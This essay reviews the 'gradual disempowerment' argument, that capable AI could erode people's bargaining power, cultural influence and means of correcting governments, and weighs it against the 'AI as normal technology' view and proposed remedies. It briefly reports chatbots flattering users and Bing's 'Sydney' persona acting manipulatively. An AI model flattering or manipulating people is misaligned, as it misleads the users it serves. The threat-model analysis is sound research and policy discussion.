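The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. People who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

A strike costs a government less when less of its revenue comes from taxes on wages. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from these taxes, and a quarter of all workers go on strike. It loses 20% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If wage taxes supplied only 10% of its revenue, the same strike would cost it 2.5%, which it could probably ignore.

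Oil states show that a government can function, and even keep its citizens well off, without needing most of them to work productively. But the effect of oil money seems to depend on the kind of government a country already had. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one, which is mildly reassuring for present democracies. Some other countries may rely on oil because bad government had already held back the rest of their economies, in which case oil is not the whole cause of their politics.

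In another respect, the comparison understates the danger, because oil states still need people to pump the oil and keep order. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down a monarchy funded largely by oil revenue. If machines did the work of oil workers and police, a state would not have to fear such strikes. Oil states are fair evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need, but they provide little evidence of how governments would treat people whose labour they don't need either.

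### Losing the means of correction

The earlier failures mostly made errors more common, more widespread or harder to spot, but people could usually still correct them. Robodebt, for example, ended after people took the government to court. Gradual disempowerment would weaken people's ability to correct such errors.

Whether an institution corrects its errors could matter more than how many it makes. Suppose one institution makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year, each harming one person, and takes about a year to correct each one. At any time, about 1,000 people are suffering from a mistake. A second institution makes only 100 such mistakes a year but never corrects them, so after ten years 1,000 people are suffering, and the number keeps growing. Someone comparing the two in their first year would prefer the second.

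Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people might notice harm from AI but no longer have the means to correct it. In doing so, they challenge a common assumption about AI risk, reflected in Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice and correct a harmful AI system that did not seek power.

### How capable AI would have to be

The steps in the argument require very different levels of ability. The last column gives a rough judgement of where AI stands in late 2026.

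| Step | What AI would have to do | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can no longer obstruct bad orders | Routine office work, acceptably and cheaply | Partly |
| Culture depends less on people | Write, recommend and converse well enough that people choose it | Largely |
| Workers lose most of their bargaining power | Most jobs, including physical ones, for less than people can live on | Only some jobs |
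| Governments can ignore their citizens | Produce most taxable wealth, and police and defend the state | No, though AI already helps with surveillance |
| People cannot reverse the change | Keep power stations, chip factories and the AI itself running without human help | No |

None of these steps requires a radically superhuman system, but the argument as a whole depends on AI much more capable than today's. The last three steps require machines that can do most kinds of work, including manual work, as well as people and more cheaply. Millions of such machines working together might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if none of them was brilliant.

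The early steps could do harm even if later ones, such as staffing the army with robots, never happen. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI loses the people who might have objected to an absurd order.

### Other routes to a lasting catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. The first is "decisive", such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The second is "accumulative", where many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

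Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate and drift into war. Society might have survived any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to handle.

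Kasirzadeh describes a different danger from gradual disempowerment. In her scenario institutions stop working, whereas the institutions Kulveit and colleagues describe may work better than ever but no longer serve people. Her scenario requires less capable AI than theirs but more bad luck, including a very successful attack. It illustrates how harms could combine but does not estimate how likely that is.

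*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that AI could be a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. In the case of AI, an arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers, and misinformation could make people refuse vaccines in a pandemic.

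If a pandemic had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation this century, and distrust that AI had helped to spread raised this to 1.5%, AI would account for a third of the risk without having started the pandemic. This argument assumes the least about AI's capabilities, since Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately consider only current and near-term systems. But they also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce such risks, for example by speeding up vaccine research, so they can't say whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. It also looks less certain that AI raises the risk by spreading misinformation after the large experiments on social media feeds, most of which found little effect on people's attitudes.

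### When people stop noticing the loss

Culture is a special case because it shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) is named after a process in which AI gradually takes over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. AI can displace people as makers of songs and stories, as editors who decide what others see, and as the friends and advisers with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last of these the most serious.

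People notice when they lose their jobs, and may notice when their votes no longer matter, but if their tastes and values change, they may feel that nothing is wrong. Consumer boycotts and elections are poor safeguards against such changes, because people use them only when they object to something.

This worry is reasonable, and the experiments on sycophantic chatbots lend it some support, since people preferred the flattering version that made them less willing to apologise. But it is difficult to test. People might be satisfied only because their values have been captured, so no survey can show that everything is fine. Ordinary cultural change also looks much the same from the inside. Many people today hold values that would have baffled their great-grandparents, and few regard this as a loss.

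Sahoo's main example is also weaker than it sounds. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney. Conversations with it spread online and presumably entered the training data of later models, some of which can easily slip into a similar character. Sahoo describes this as a cultural strain spread by the AI training loop rather than by people, but people sought Sydney out, posted the conversations and wrote news stories about them. Companies also noticed and now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

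### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread over decades, that people can stay in control of it, and that neither requires drastic policies. They also consider electricity a normal technology, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

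"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

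Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to change rather than disappear. As machines take over more tasks, people will spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies will want this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among makers of self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. The objection is fair, especially here, because Kulveit and colleagues never said that the change would be quick. Electricity did replace steam in factories, though it took decades. Slow adoption gives people time to act but does not ensure that they will.

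The more important disagreement is over control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every AI decision, the approval usually becomes a formality or the firm loses to a less careful rival. This is very close to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are better methods of control, such as audits, automatic shutdowns and limits on what a system can access. They also argue that regulation has ended many races to cut corners on safety, citing meatpacking, mining and steamboats.

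Those precedents are encouraging, but the governments that regulated mines depended on miners' taxes and, increasingly, their votes. The two sides disagree about whether governments would still act if they needed people less. The essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, although control of the army is central to the argument about states. It describes social media as a case where regulation came slowly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. A slow loss of influence would be at least as hard to blame on anyone.

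The two sides have more in common than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, and describe AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society", but they doubt that these problems would amount to an existential catastrophe. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that resilience, the ability to adapt to shocks nobody predicted, matters for diffuse harms as well as for disasters. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) says that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

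### Whether AI is already replacing people

If AI were already making people unnecessary, we should see it in how much employers use AI and whom they employ. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (from the blog How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people's adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

Earlier studies cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly found that AI brought professionals modest benefits and mostly helped them with their work instead of replacing them, although a few occupations, such as copywriters and translators, had lost many jobs. Those studies involved much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so they may understate how much work AI can now take over.

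For most kinds of work, then, the third premise remains a prediction. But the fact that people still have jobs is weak evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the people still needed for essential tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Both sides therefore expect most people to have jobs at this stage, and a rise in wages would not show which side is right.

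A drop in the hiring of beginners may be an earlier warning sign than a drop in total employment. If firms stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work, there will be fewer experienced people in ten years, and the firms may have to rely on AI.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even then, he says, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved very quickly. Most of the work of running a ministry is hard to check, which suggests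 that governments will need capable officials for some time yet.

### Whether loyal AI would protect people

Another objection is that people would have AI on their side too. If everyone had an assistant that faithfully pursued their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist.

But an AI's loyalty to one person does not protect anyone else. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm society if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. A company's loyal AI would help it replace its staff. The staff would have loyal assistants too, but even very capable assistants couldn't win a pay rise for workers the company no longer needed.

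People might instead keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case power passed from some people to others, and the aristocrats were not left destitute. But the example suggests that owning assets is not enough to keep influence in a rapidly changing economy, and most people own far less than those aristocrats did.

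The objection is much stronger if people act early, because they still have votes, jobs and savings, and AI could help millions of them understand a complicated bill or organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. Loyal delegates would have to tell their users unwelcome things, but users tend to prefer AI that agrees with them.

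### Whether the loss would be permanent

Societies have recovered from conquest, famine and dictatorship, so a loss of human influence need not be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a crisis in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies largely recovered from COVID-19, and connections between countries helped vaccines to spread.

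Kulveit and colleagues have a better reason to expect the loss of influence to be permanent. In the past, people relied on being able to withhold their cooperation to regain influence. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers could stop the trains. If machines did both jobs, a government could survive without public consent, and people would lose their usual means of regaining influence.

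As long as AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that need human workers, people keep a kind of veto over it. That veto would be hard to use, because shutting down systems that run hospitals and food deliveries would hurt everyone at once, and a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. The loss of influence could therefore become very difficult to reverse well before it became impossible. The argument that it would be permanent is plausible, but it depends entirely on the last steps toward AI that no longer needs human workers, which are also the steps furthest from anything AI can do now.

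### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. The proposals so far try to measure the loss of human influence, slow it down, strengthen people's influence or change the institutions.

Measurement would have to detect a loss of influence while people could still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and how many major company decisions AI makes. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, part of which is

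participation = time with people / (time with people + time with AI)

Someone who spends three hours a day talking to people and one talking to AI would score 0.75. This measure is easy to follow, but hours are only a rough guide to influence, since a ten-minute conversation can change a person's mind more than a day of small talk. For harms that build up across several areas, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of monitoring bodies that share information, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

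Governments could slow the change by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Such rules would have to apply in most large economies, because a country that gave up the benefits alone would fall behind the others. They would also need to prevent human reviewers from approving decisions without scrutinising them. Kulveit and colleagues regard these rules mainly as a way to gain time.

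Sahoo would give permanent citizens' assemblies binding authority over cultural uses of AI, such as companion chatbots, and require approval before companies release a new kind of cultural AI product. Unless the assemblies worked much faster than their proposed 18-month cycle, they would delay many harmless products. Sahoo also admits that a community might freely choose changes that the index counts as a loss.

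More ambitious proposals would align institutions along with AI. Edelman and colleagues describe how a wish for friendship becomes an engagement score for a feed, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Each step loses information, and by the end nobody can tell whether anyone made a friend. They want AI systems and institutions to record what people value and why, so that a company could distinguish a friendship from a compulsion to scroll. The approach would have to work even while investors still want revenue, and they describe it as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

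In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the economy has to change first, because AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth will pursue it too. They propose capping resource use, managing AI as a common good and favouring tools that extend people's abilities over agents that act alone. Such tools would keep people necessary, which is the condition that Kulveit and colleagues most want to preserve. But if agents are cheaper, governments would have to keep favouring tools despite pressure from their own companies and from every country that chose differently.
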